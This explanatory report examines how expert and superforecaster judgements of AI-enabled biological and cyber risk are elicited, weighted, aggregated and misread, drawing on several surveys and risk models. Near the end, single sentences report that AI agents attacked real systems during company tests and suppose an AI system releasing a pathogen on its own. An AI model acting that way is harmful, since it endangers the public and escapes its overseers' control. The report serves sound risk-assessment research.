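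With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value. An expert with eight answers outside the range is overconfident. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least that badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could capture every answer by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organisers can set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight. In practice, calibration affects the weight more, because a poor calibration score can shrink it by a factor of thousands, while the score for narrowness varies much less.

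Weighting experts unequally does not always change the result much. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the method in 2019 to ask 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. *Scalable Delphi* reports that, for 2050 under strong warming, the weighted median was close to the equal-weight median of about 120 millimetres.

Glaciologists can take a test on recent measurements of the same ice sheets. Suitable test questions are much harder to find for biological attacks, because hardly any have happened. An organiser could ask about failure rates in laboratories or the size of past outbreaks, but someone who knows the answers may have no idea how many people want to cause an epidemic. Trials such as Active Site's offer better material for questions, but only about what novices can do.

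### Turning five forecasts into one

Most studies collect forecasts and summarise them with a simple formula. Suppose five people put the probability of some catastrophe at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%.

The median is the middle value, 0.3%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 11.405% ÷ 5, or about 2.3%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so 10% becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.111. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives about 0.00279, which converts back to a probability of about 0.28%.

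The mean is about eight times each of the other two results, and nearly all of it comes from one person's forecast of 10%. Without that forecast, the mean would be 0.35%. Changing a single answer affects the three formulas differently.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five forecasts as given | 0.3% | 2.28% | 0.28% |
| Highest forecast rises from 10% to 20% | 0.3% | 4.28% | 0.33% |
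| Lowest forecast falls from 0.005% to 0.0005% | 0.3% | 2.28% | 0.18% |

The median is useful for describing the typical respondent, or when researchers expect careless answers and typing errors. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are, even if they have good reasons. Medians can also fail to add up to 100% when the answers they summarize do. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians add up to 30%. Murphy and colleagues therefore report averages when their panel divides 100% among scenarios.

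The mean is defensible if the reader thinks any of the five estimates might be right and has no idea which. There is then a one-in-five chance that the risk is 10%, which a planner can't ignore. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the mean implies about 22,800 expected deaths and the median 3,000. But one confused or mischievous respondent can determine the mean.

The geometric mean of odds compares estimates by their ratios, so going from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as going from 1% to 10%. It makes sense when respondents differ by orders of magnitude and each knows something the others don't. It is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, which people are least able to tell apart. If anyone answers zero, the group's result is zero, so analysts have to replace zeros with some small number, and their choice affects the result.

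None of the three formulas is correct in general. A headline figure for expert opinion therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it, and two groups can be compared only if their figures come from the same formula.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A scoring rule measures how good a forecast was once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The rule is "proper", meaning that people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes that a risk is 1% can expect a score of 0.00990 if they report 1% and 0.00995 if they report 0.3%.

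The honest forecast scores better, but by so little that it would take a huge number of questions to tell the two forecasts apart. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, penalizes people who wrongly dismiss a risk more heavily than the Brier score does. If the catastrophe occurs, a person who said 10% scores 2.3, one who said 1% scores 4.6, and one who said 0.005% scores 9.9. On the Brier scale, the last two would score nearly the same, at 0.98 and almost 1.00.

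No scoring rule can make up for a shortage of events. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of 50 years without an event is 86%. If it is 1% a year, the chance is still 61%. Such a record would only slightly favour the lower forecast, and AI policymakers can't wait that long. Researchers therefore score people on questions that resolve sooner and hope that the skill carries over to forecasts of rare events.

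### What a conditional forecast means

Many surveys ask for the probability of a disaster on the assumption that AI reaches some level of ability. Such conditional forecasts have to fit together. If E is the disaster and C is the condition, then

P(E) = P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not C) × (1 − P(C)),

where P(E|C) means the probability of E given that C happens. Take a forecaster who gives C a 25% chance, and who puts the risk of disaster at 2% if C happens and 0.4% if it doesn't. Her overall risk must be 2% × 0.25 + 0.4% × 0.75, which is 0.8%. If she had said 0.4% overall, she would have contradicted herself, because the first part of the sum alone is 0.5%. Organisers can use the rule to catch such slips and ask people to think again. It can't tell them which of the numbers is wrong, and a perfectly consistent set of forecasts can still be far from the truth.

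The difference between 2% and 0.4% reflects other changes that would accompany C, so it doesn't isolate the effect of C itself. Suppose C is the event that an AI system outperforms most virologists at troubleshooting experiments by 2028. If that happens, AI has probably also improved at planning and design, and more people are probably using it. The forecaster's 2% includes the risk from all of these changes, as well as the reduction in risk from any new safeguards she expects governments to adopt in response.

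To isolate the effect of a condition, a forecaster would have to compare two worlds that differ only in that condition and its consequences. Survey questions seldom ask for that comparison, though respondents who read "if AI can do this" may make it anyway. When Parry and colleagues' respondents roughly doubled their forecasts after imagining a successful laboratory trial, some of the increase may have reflected what they would infer from such a result about AI in general.

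### Breaking a risk into factors

A risk model comes closer to answering the causal question, because its builder can change one factor and hold the others fixed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces this engineering approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large effort to estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by dividing it into smaller failures. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and works forward through what might follow. Both assume that engineers can list the ways a system can fail, which is much easier for a reactor than for people trying to do harm.

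Righetti's model of bioterrorism, described earlier, has six parameters:

- how many people there are of a given type;
- what share of them could do the laboratory work;
- what share the authorities would still catch or stop;
- what share would make an attempt in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
- how many people an epidemic would kill.

He estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else. In the main AI scenario, he raises the share of each group who could do the work, doubles the rate of attempts in the two less expert groups, and changes nothing else.

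Laying the model out like this lets a critic see which assumptions to challenge. For example, the scenario includes AI that helps attackers avoid detection, yet the share of attackers whom the authorities catch stays the same. A reader who thinks that AI would help attackers more than the police, or the reverse, can change that one number and see how much it matters. The previous section's two counts of capable Americans have the same benefit, since readers can see that the hundredfold difference between their totals comes mostly from a single factor.

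Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review the report and give their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the AI scenario, while his rose from 0.15% to 1.05%. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year by their estimates and from 2,000 to 14,000 by his. The match is encouraging, but the reviewers used his structure and had read his reasoning, so they were not an independent check on either.

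Multiplying the central values in such a model may not reproduce its overall estimate. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would mean 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports about 2,000. This is probably because he uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every parameter from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. When the ranges are lopsided, the central result can differ noticeably from what multiplying the central values would give.

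Multiplication also magnifies small errors. If a model multiplies six factors and each is twice as high as it should be, the result is 64 times too high. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how small doubts compound in a similar way in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The fragment studied had seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would have been about 70%.

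Analysts must therefore choose how finely to divide a risk. Murray and colleagues argue that smaller factors are easier to think about and show which steps hold an attacker back. But a model with many small steps leaves out routes its builders did not think of, whereas an expert who judges the whole attack at once may allow for such routes without being able to list them. Experts may also picture different routes when they estimate separate steps, and the product of their estimates then describes an attack that none of them had in mind.

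### The cyber models

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They split the chance of success into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and ask for the probability of each stage given that the attacker has completed the one before. These probabilities can be multiplied to give the overall chance of success, so a small improvement at every stage can raise it substantially. In an attack with ten stages, raising the chance of success at each stage from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from 11% to 35%.

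For attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues drew on incident records and asked a specialist to review each model. They tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities he was to check, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is a good sign, though it comes from a single reviewer.

There were few records of attacks with AI, so the experts had to reason from test scores. For a typical question, they assumed that a certain hacking puzzle was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, then estimated how likely a criminal group with that system would be to complete a given stage of an attack. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the puzzles represent real attacks, and some stages, such as deceiving an employee, have little in common with any of the puzzles.

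The human panel worked on only one of the nine models, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Five simulated experts supplied the AI-related estimates for the rest. With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine. In some models, AI raised losses mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

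The two exceptions were espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, where the estimated losses fell. To justify their estimates, the simulated experts wrote that AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original models. Cutting off a range's long upper tail lowers its mean even if the best guess doesn't change, so part of the apparent fall came from the elicitation rather than from beliefs about AI.

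Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that specialists could point to the values they dispute. The models are better suited to this modest aim than to forecasting losses.

### Whether simulated experts are any good

A simulated expert is an LLM told to answer as, for example, a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. It costs little and can produce thousands of estimates. The evidence so far is mixed on whether those estimates deserve any trust.

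*Scalable Delphi* describes a test with known answers. The researchers hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked five simulated experts, played by GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, to estimate it from the other agents' scores. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, which suggests that the models were using what they knew about particular AI systems. Using that knowledge is a sensible way to predict a benchmark score, but the test provides little evidence about whether the models can judge how many criminals will attempt an attack.

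The simulated experts' estimates were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The correct estimates for real attacks aren't known, so researchers compare simulated panels with human ones. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average. For open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. When the model multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human panel's estimates as with the simulated panel's.

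*Scalable Delphi* repeated the exercise against the same human panel and found a different pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated larger increases than the humans did for attackers with the most capable AI, while GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to the humans'. Murray and colleagues had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and different prompts. Simulated experts' estimates are therefore not consistently higher or lower than human ones, so a fixed adjustment can't correct them.

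A panel of five simulated experts played by one LLM is closer to one expert answering five times than to five people. In the first round, estimates from different characters played by the same LLM differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same character played by different LLMs differed by 4.8. After the exchange of views, the difference between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between LLMs shrank only to 4.4. Agreement within a single-LLM panel is therefore no reason to be more confident in its estimate.

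Agreement with humans is a weak standard because humans disagree with each other. In an earlier study, two panels of security experts answered the same questions, and their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel's average, so it was far from the other's.

### How wording changes the answer

One question in the ransomware study was about the average ransom among victims who pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay about $550,000. Most of the simulated experts in *Scalable Delphi* multiplied these figures and started from about $165,000, the average over all victims. When the researchers stated explicitly that the question covered only victims who pay, GPT-5.1's answers moved to within 6% of the human median. The apparent disagreement about AI had come from different readings of the question. The researchers could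 discover this because the LLMs had written down their reasoning and could answer the question again. With a human panel, the misunderstanding might have ended up in the results as a difference of opinion.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its own report. LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of that year, choose each one as the best match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

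The share of panellists expected to choose "rapid" in 2030 can differ from the probability that the panel as a whole will settle on it. Two panellists could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might be certain that opinion will split, with 23% of colleagues choosing "rapid" and most of the rest choosing "moderate", and so see almost no chance that the panel as a whole will settle on "rapid". The other might expect everyone to agree and give "rapid" a 23% chance of being the unanimous choice. The answer equals a probability only for panellists who expect everyone to agree, and the survey did not ask who expected that.

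After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute asked about a later panel vote because the organisers can score forecasts against it, while no outside fact will settle which of three long descriptions fits the world best. Because the question asks for the "best match", a person who expects less progress than even the slow scenario describes still has to choose "slow".

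The format of the answer can matter as much as the question. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked members of the public to estimate very small risks, either as percentages or as odds ("one in X"), and people who answered in odds gave much lower probabilities. On a percentage scale, 1% looks like a natural way to say "hardly ever", and a person who means one in a million has to write 0.0001%. With odds, a million is as easy to write as a hundred. The lower answers are not necessarily the true ones, because many people may have no settled belief about whether a remote danger is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, so their answers depend partly on the format.

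## Surveys of specialists and forecasters

Specialists disagreed about the danger of biological attacks years before chatbots could give advice on them. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) reported a Delphi study of 59 experts. At the time, an upcoming analysis of biological research was to consider, among other dangers, whether publishing results might lower barriers to weapons development. Boddie and colleagues argued that such an analysis first needs estimates of how likely an attack is and how much legitimate research could be misused. They surveyed experts because data on attacks were scarce.

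The questions covered who would be most likely to carry out an attack, which agent they would use, whether intelligence agencies could anticipate it, and which biodefence experiments were appropriate. The answers varied considerably, according to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*. Participants with training in biological science often thought an attack less likely than the other participants did. Participants over 50 thought an attack more likely than those aged 21 to 49 did.

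Biologists may have given lower estimates because they know how often experiments fail, or because they wanted to avoid new restrictions on their own work. The age difference is just as hard to interpret. Older experts may have been influenced by the Cold War weapons programmes, or more of them may have come from careers in security, in which case the age difference partly reflects profession. Splitting 59 people by age and profession would leave about 15 in each group, too few to separate the two effects.

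The disagreement also persisted through the rounds of a Delphi study, so it probably did not arise only because the experts had not heard each other's arguments. Much the same team ran another Delphi study on government research to understand biological threats, and concluded that the government needed such research but that people still had to discuss which experiments nobody should do (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*). Some of the present dispute about AI is an older dispute about biology, because anyone estimating how much AI adds to a risk starts from a view of how large the risk already was.

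### The 2025 survey of experts and superforecasters

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) is the full paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 46 experts with a mix of laboratory and security backgrounds, and 22 superforecasters. Among the experts, 78% had doctorates, and the most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%). They answered the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and the institute published the results in July 2025.

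Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. No deliberate attack in recent decades has come near that threshold, so the base rate is of little use. On its face, "human-caused" also includes a laboratory accident, which could happen without any novice gaining a new skill.

The participants then estimated the same probability under 13 assumptions about what LLMs could do. One was that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 showed AI matching the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Another was that AI had enabled half of non-experts to carry out a particular laboratory task.

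| Assumption | Experts' median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do the laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold, or 1.2 percentage points. At a constant rate, such an epidemic would happen about once every 330 years at 0.3% and once every 67 years at 1.5%.

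The experts' median risk estimate was 0.25 points higher when they assumed that AI did well on a written test than when they assumed that half of non-experts could do real laboratory work. This is odd because the second assumption seems closer to an attack. Perhaps the experts took a high VCT score as a sign that AI could help with many kinds of virology, whereas the laboratory assumption named a single task. The difference is also small enough to be noise.

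The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. In the exercise that Williams analysed, however, superforecasters were mostly less worried than specialists. Surveys about biology therefore don't always find a gap between the two groups. Members of each group may still disagree widely even when the medians are similar. The institute's chart of the experts' forecasts includes 95% confidence intervals, but these show how precisely the survey estimates the median, not how widely individual answers vary.

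The median in Righetti's smaller survey rose by a similar ratio, about sixfold. But Righetti thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run his survey, so the two surveys are not fully independent evidence.

### What the fivefold increase means

The experts said what they would expect if AI reached a certain score, and most of them thought it was years away from doing so. *TIME* reported this under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", which wrongly applied their prediction to the AI of the day.

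By the coherence rule explained in the previous section, a person who puts the baseline risk at 0.3% and the risk after the VCT result at 1.5% can give that result at most a 20% chance (0.3% ÷ 1.5%), and can go that high only if they believe there is no risk without it. If they put the risk without the result at 0.2%, they must give the result about an 8% chance. Low figures like these are consistent with a panel that expected AI to take until after 2030 to achieve the result.

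The rule applies to each person but not to a group's medians. In the following invented figures, each respondent's answers are consistent.

| | Chance of the VCT result | Risk with the result | Risk without it | Overall risk | Increase if the result occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3-fold |
| Respondent B | 5% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.17% | 8.8-fold |
| Respondent C | 40% | 5% | 1% | 2.6% | 1.9-fold |
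| Median | 40% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.9-fold |

Someone who held all of the first three median values would have to put the overall risk at 0.72%, but the median overall risk is 0.3%. The figures differ because the medians in different columns come from different people, not because anyone made a mistake.

In the invented group, dividing the median risk with the result by the median overall risk gives a fivefold increase (1.5% ÷ 0.3%), the same as the real survey's headline figure. But the last column shows that the group's median respondent expects the risk to less than double. So the institute's two medians don't establish that the typical expert expected a fivefold increase. Finding that out would require calculating each expert's ratio and taking the median of those ratios.

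### How much the safeguards would help

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% depended on two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and would keep the models' weights private so that outsiders could not run altered copies. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. When *TIME* reported on the survey, these companies were not legally required to screen orders.

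Together, the safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability had added. AI would probably still contribute more than the remaining 0.1 points. Screening DNA orders would also hinder an attacker who never used AI, so the safeguards would probably have lowered the baseline too. If they reduced it to 0.2%, AI would still double the risk.

The 0.4% forecast is also conditional on the safeguards being in place. It excludes the chance that governments fail to pass the laws or that a single company releases a capable model without protections. It is therefore evidence that experts think these measures would work, but not that they expect the risk to stay near 0.4%.

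### The test result that came years early

The median participant also forecast that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT until after 2030. Unknown to the participants, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, was already testing AI systems on the test. By April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top-performing virologists. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

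The forecast was off by more than five years for an event that was only months away, which raises doubts about the rest of the survey. How serious those doubts are depends on what the participants misjudged. To forecast the date, they had to judge how fast AI was improving and what kind of knowledge the test required, and the second question is at least partly about biology.

There is good evidence that the specialists misjudged AI. The superforecasters made the same mistake, and they had no virology training that could have misled them. The AI system that matched the virologists must have been nearly finished when participants took the survey, so anyone closely following the leading companies' work would have had some warning. Few people can keep up with both AI and biology, which probably affected a panel recruited for its knowledge of biology.

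But a belief about biology could have led to the same error. Someone who thinks that troubleshooting depends on years of lab work would expect a system trained on text to do badly. If forecasters held this belief, o3's score suggests that more of this knowledge can be put into words than they thought, as Brent and McKelvey argue. Superforecasters could have picked up the belief from what virologists write. The forecasted dates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

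Under either explanation, the specialists could still have been right about laboratory work, and the Active Site trial found no clear gain in completed tasks. A virologist could have badly misjudged when AI would pass the test but correctly expected that passing it would not make novices competent.

Taken literally, the 1.5% figure now applies, since AI met the condition about a year before the date in the question. The experts chose the figure before they knew the result, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit their existing beliefs about current models. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute, told *TIME* that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic".

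There are two reasons to expect a lower figure. Most participants thought AI would not perform this well until the 2030s, so success by early 2026 would have meant much faster progress than they expected, and their 1.5% may include the danger from everything else AI could do by then. People who see AI pass a test early may also decide that the test is a poorer measure of danger than they had thought. In Parry and colleagues' later survey, tied to the Active Site trial, the median forecast for 2028 was again about 0.3%, although the two panels may not have included the same people.

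### National security professionals in 2026

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 111 people who work on threats more generally. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey from 30 April to 15 July 2026 with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. The Future of Life Institute funded it. In 2025, that institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

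Seventy-two percent of respondents ranked "adversarial misuse", with biological and cyber weapons given as examples, among the top three threats that AI poses to American security. This option is too broad to show whether respondents think AI lowers barriers, because it covers both a rival state that already has skilled staff and a novice with a chatbot.

Twenty-five people, mostly specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, answered the survey's questions on chemical and biological weapons. A third (33%, or about eight people) said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapon development. Another 37% (about nine) expected it to do so within two or three years, and 12% (about three) thought it unlikely ever to do so.

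Respondents could agree that the increase was "meaningful" without agreeing on its size. One person might imagine a rise from 0.3% a year to 0.4%, and another a rise to 3%. The question also did not specify who would benefit. In written answers, some respondents named small groups as the main danger, and others named states with the resources to produce weapons on a large scale.

The dispute over practical skill also appears in the written answers. Respondents broadly accepted that AI can help design pathogens but disagreed about how much this matters. One called custom design "neat and exciting and scary" but much less important than the physical and organisational work an attack requires. Others warned against assuming that today's limits would last.

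Among respondents, 52% thought AI would help attackers more than defenders in chemical and biological weapons, 12% thought the reverse, and 24% expected the two to stay roughly level. About 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the problem of dual-use research in biology, compared with 41% for chemistry.

The 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions were less divided about barriers. Among them, 68% put a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled attackers in their top three challenges, compared with 70% for the speed of attacks and 57% for their volume. Many thought the necessary capabilities already existed, and 92% said AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own faster than experts.

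The cybersecurity respondents mostly expected AI to make familiar attacks faster, more numerous and more widely available, and were less worried about wholly new ones. Several pointed out that many organisations, especially small operators of water, power and municipal systems, already have basic weaknesses that a criminal can exploit without exceptional skill. Cyberattacks also have no equivalent of growing living material, the step that some of the biology respondents considered the real obstacle.

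Even so, a high ranking shows only that respondents thought a lower barrier mattered more than the other challenges on the list. It doesn't measure uplift, such as how many more people could carry out an attack. Although 57% of respondents expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers, 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains in cyber defence in the longer run. Harm therefore need not increase as much as attackers' abilities.

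Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the 42 people who answered the cyber questions as mostly cybersecurity experts. However, only 16% of the whole sample, about 18 people, listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise. Even if all 18 answered these questions, they made up less than half of the group. Many of the others probably knew the subject through technology policy or defence, and may have been repeating what they had heard from specialists.

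The survey closed before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had attacked real systems during tests. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says that those incidents would surely have influenced the results, and that many respondents had already had to update their predictions in the preceding months.

Questions about AI disasters in general produce higher numbers but are less informative about novices. In the same survey, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI more likely than not by 2050. These events could happen in many ways that don't involve an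 untrained person gaining a dangerous skill, so the figures aren't comparable to the single-year figures of 0.3% and 1.5%.

### What volunteers' answers can show

People who think a danger is serious are more likely to agree to take part in a panel about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and personal recommendations, and acknowledge that the 111 who answered may overrepresent those who see AI as an important policy issue. About 80 of the 111 put adversarial misuse among their top three threats. The share among all 350 could therefore range from 23%, if none of the other 239 would have done so, to 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the 111 answers can't show where the true share falls between them.

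The experts the Forecasting Research Institute recruited from workshops on AI and biosecurity know the subject, but many presumably attended because they already thought AI might make biology more dangerous. Only eight of the 46 experts claimed expertise in laboratory work alone, while 11 claimed it in biosecurity alone, so the recruits from molecular biology laboratories may not have balanced the panel much.

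With eight people, a 95% confidence interval for the median must span the full range of answers. The survey therefore can't show whether bench scientists see less danger than security analysts, as the biologists did in 2015. Confidence intervals are also designed for random samples. With volunteers, they understate the uncertainty because the people who declined may think differently.

A survey of volunteers can show that informed people disagree, but not how common each view is in the profession. If some of the 25 weapons specialists believe that AI already raises the risk and others believe it never will, the specialists have no consensus, whatever the people who declined would have said.

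Comparing each person's answers to two questions is also safer than treating either answer as the profession's view. Someone inclined to give high probabilities will probably do so both times, so much of that tendency cancels out in the difference between them. It doesn't cancel out completely, because people who attend workshops on AI and biology may expect AI to make an unusually large difference.

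The Forecasting Research Institute told *TIME* that it planned to survey the same experts again. The institute could then check whether they meant their conditional forecasts by comparing each expert's new estimate with the one they had given for the case where AI matched the virologists. An expert who had said 1.5% for that case but still answered 0.3% might have learned something reassuring about laboratory work, or might never have thought that matching the virologists mattered as much as their first answer implied.

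## Structured debates between specialists and forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated each other and forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and disease, with some forecasts extending to 2100. Most of the surveys described so far recorded the views of specialists and superforecasters without having them debate.

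Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, which is hard when the outcome may be decades away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments suit extreme risks badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT's organisers therefore rewarded participants for persuading people as well as for being right.

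### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated the questions again and resubmitted their forecasts. Each team kept a shared page with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the reasons someone might go higher or lower, and the main points of disagreement.

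The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Because participants could not wait until 2100 to be paid for longer-term forecasts, the organisers also tested bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk. Williams reports that they included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two doctors and a professor, some of whom had more than one role. Six worked on health security, and only two gave synthetic biology or bioengineering as their field. The institute found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and through the online forum of Effective Altruism, a movement that gives such threats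 high priority. It expects its biorisk experts to be more worried than, for example, people at a global health security conference.

Seven of the 14 experts completed the final survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters. The median of seven answers is one person's answer, so the experts' figures below could have been quite different if one or two others had stayed.

### Forecasts of engineered and natural pandemics

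The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. They also asked about pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. These are the median forecasts for the period to 2100.

| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% | 4% | 10.25% |
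| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts' median estimate was almost four times the superforecasters' for an engineered catastrophe (3% versus 0.8%) and 100 times as high for extinction (1% versus 0.01%). Dividing each group's risk of extinction by its risk of catastrophe implies that about one engineered catastrophe in three would end in extinction according to the experts, and about one in 80 according to the superforecasters. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people, but it suggests that the groups disagreed more about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe than about whether someone would cause one.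 The number of people who can make a dangerous pathogen affects the chance of a catastrophe much more than the chance that one would end in extinction.

Participants never debated the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens. The organisers feared that written arguments would give dangerous ideas to people who might use them, so they put these questions in private surveys before and after the tournament and asked for no explanations. The teams did discuss pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity. After that discussion, the experts' medians were still more than twice the superforecasters'.

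Both groups nevertheless thought biology less likely to cause a catastrophe or extinction than AI or nuclear weapons.

### More attacks, but no large ones

Other questions covered specific routes to disaster before 2050, and the experts' answers are hard to reconcile with their forecasts of catastrophe. The organisers asked for the expected number of events, so a 30% chance of one event counts as 0.3.

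| Expected events by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by non-state groups or individuals killing over 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks by states killing over 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attacks by non-state groups or individuals killing over 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Attacks by states killing over 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The experts expected more attacks than the superforecasters did, but none that killed 100,000 people. Yet they gave a higher probability to an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Someone who spreads a 3% risk evenly from 2022 to 2100 puts about one percentage point of it before 2050. If they also think the catastrophe would be deliberate, they should expect at least 0.01 attacks that kill 100,000 people by then.

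Williams offers two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Or the experts may have had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own, which they might not have counted as an attack by a state or anyone else.

The apparent contradiction may have a more ordinary explanation. The difference between 0.01 and zero is small, and some experts may have given the most likely number of large attacks, which is zero, instead of the average. They may have expected most of the danger to come after 2050. An engineered pathogen could also escape by accident, although the experts expected fewer deadly escapes than the superforecasters did. Most of the biological questions were optional, so different experts may have answered each one. Comparing each expert's answers would show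 how many contradicted themselves.

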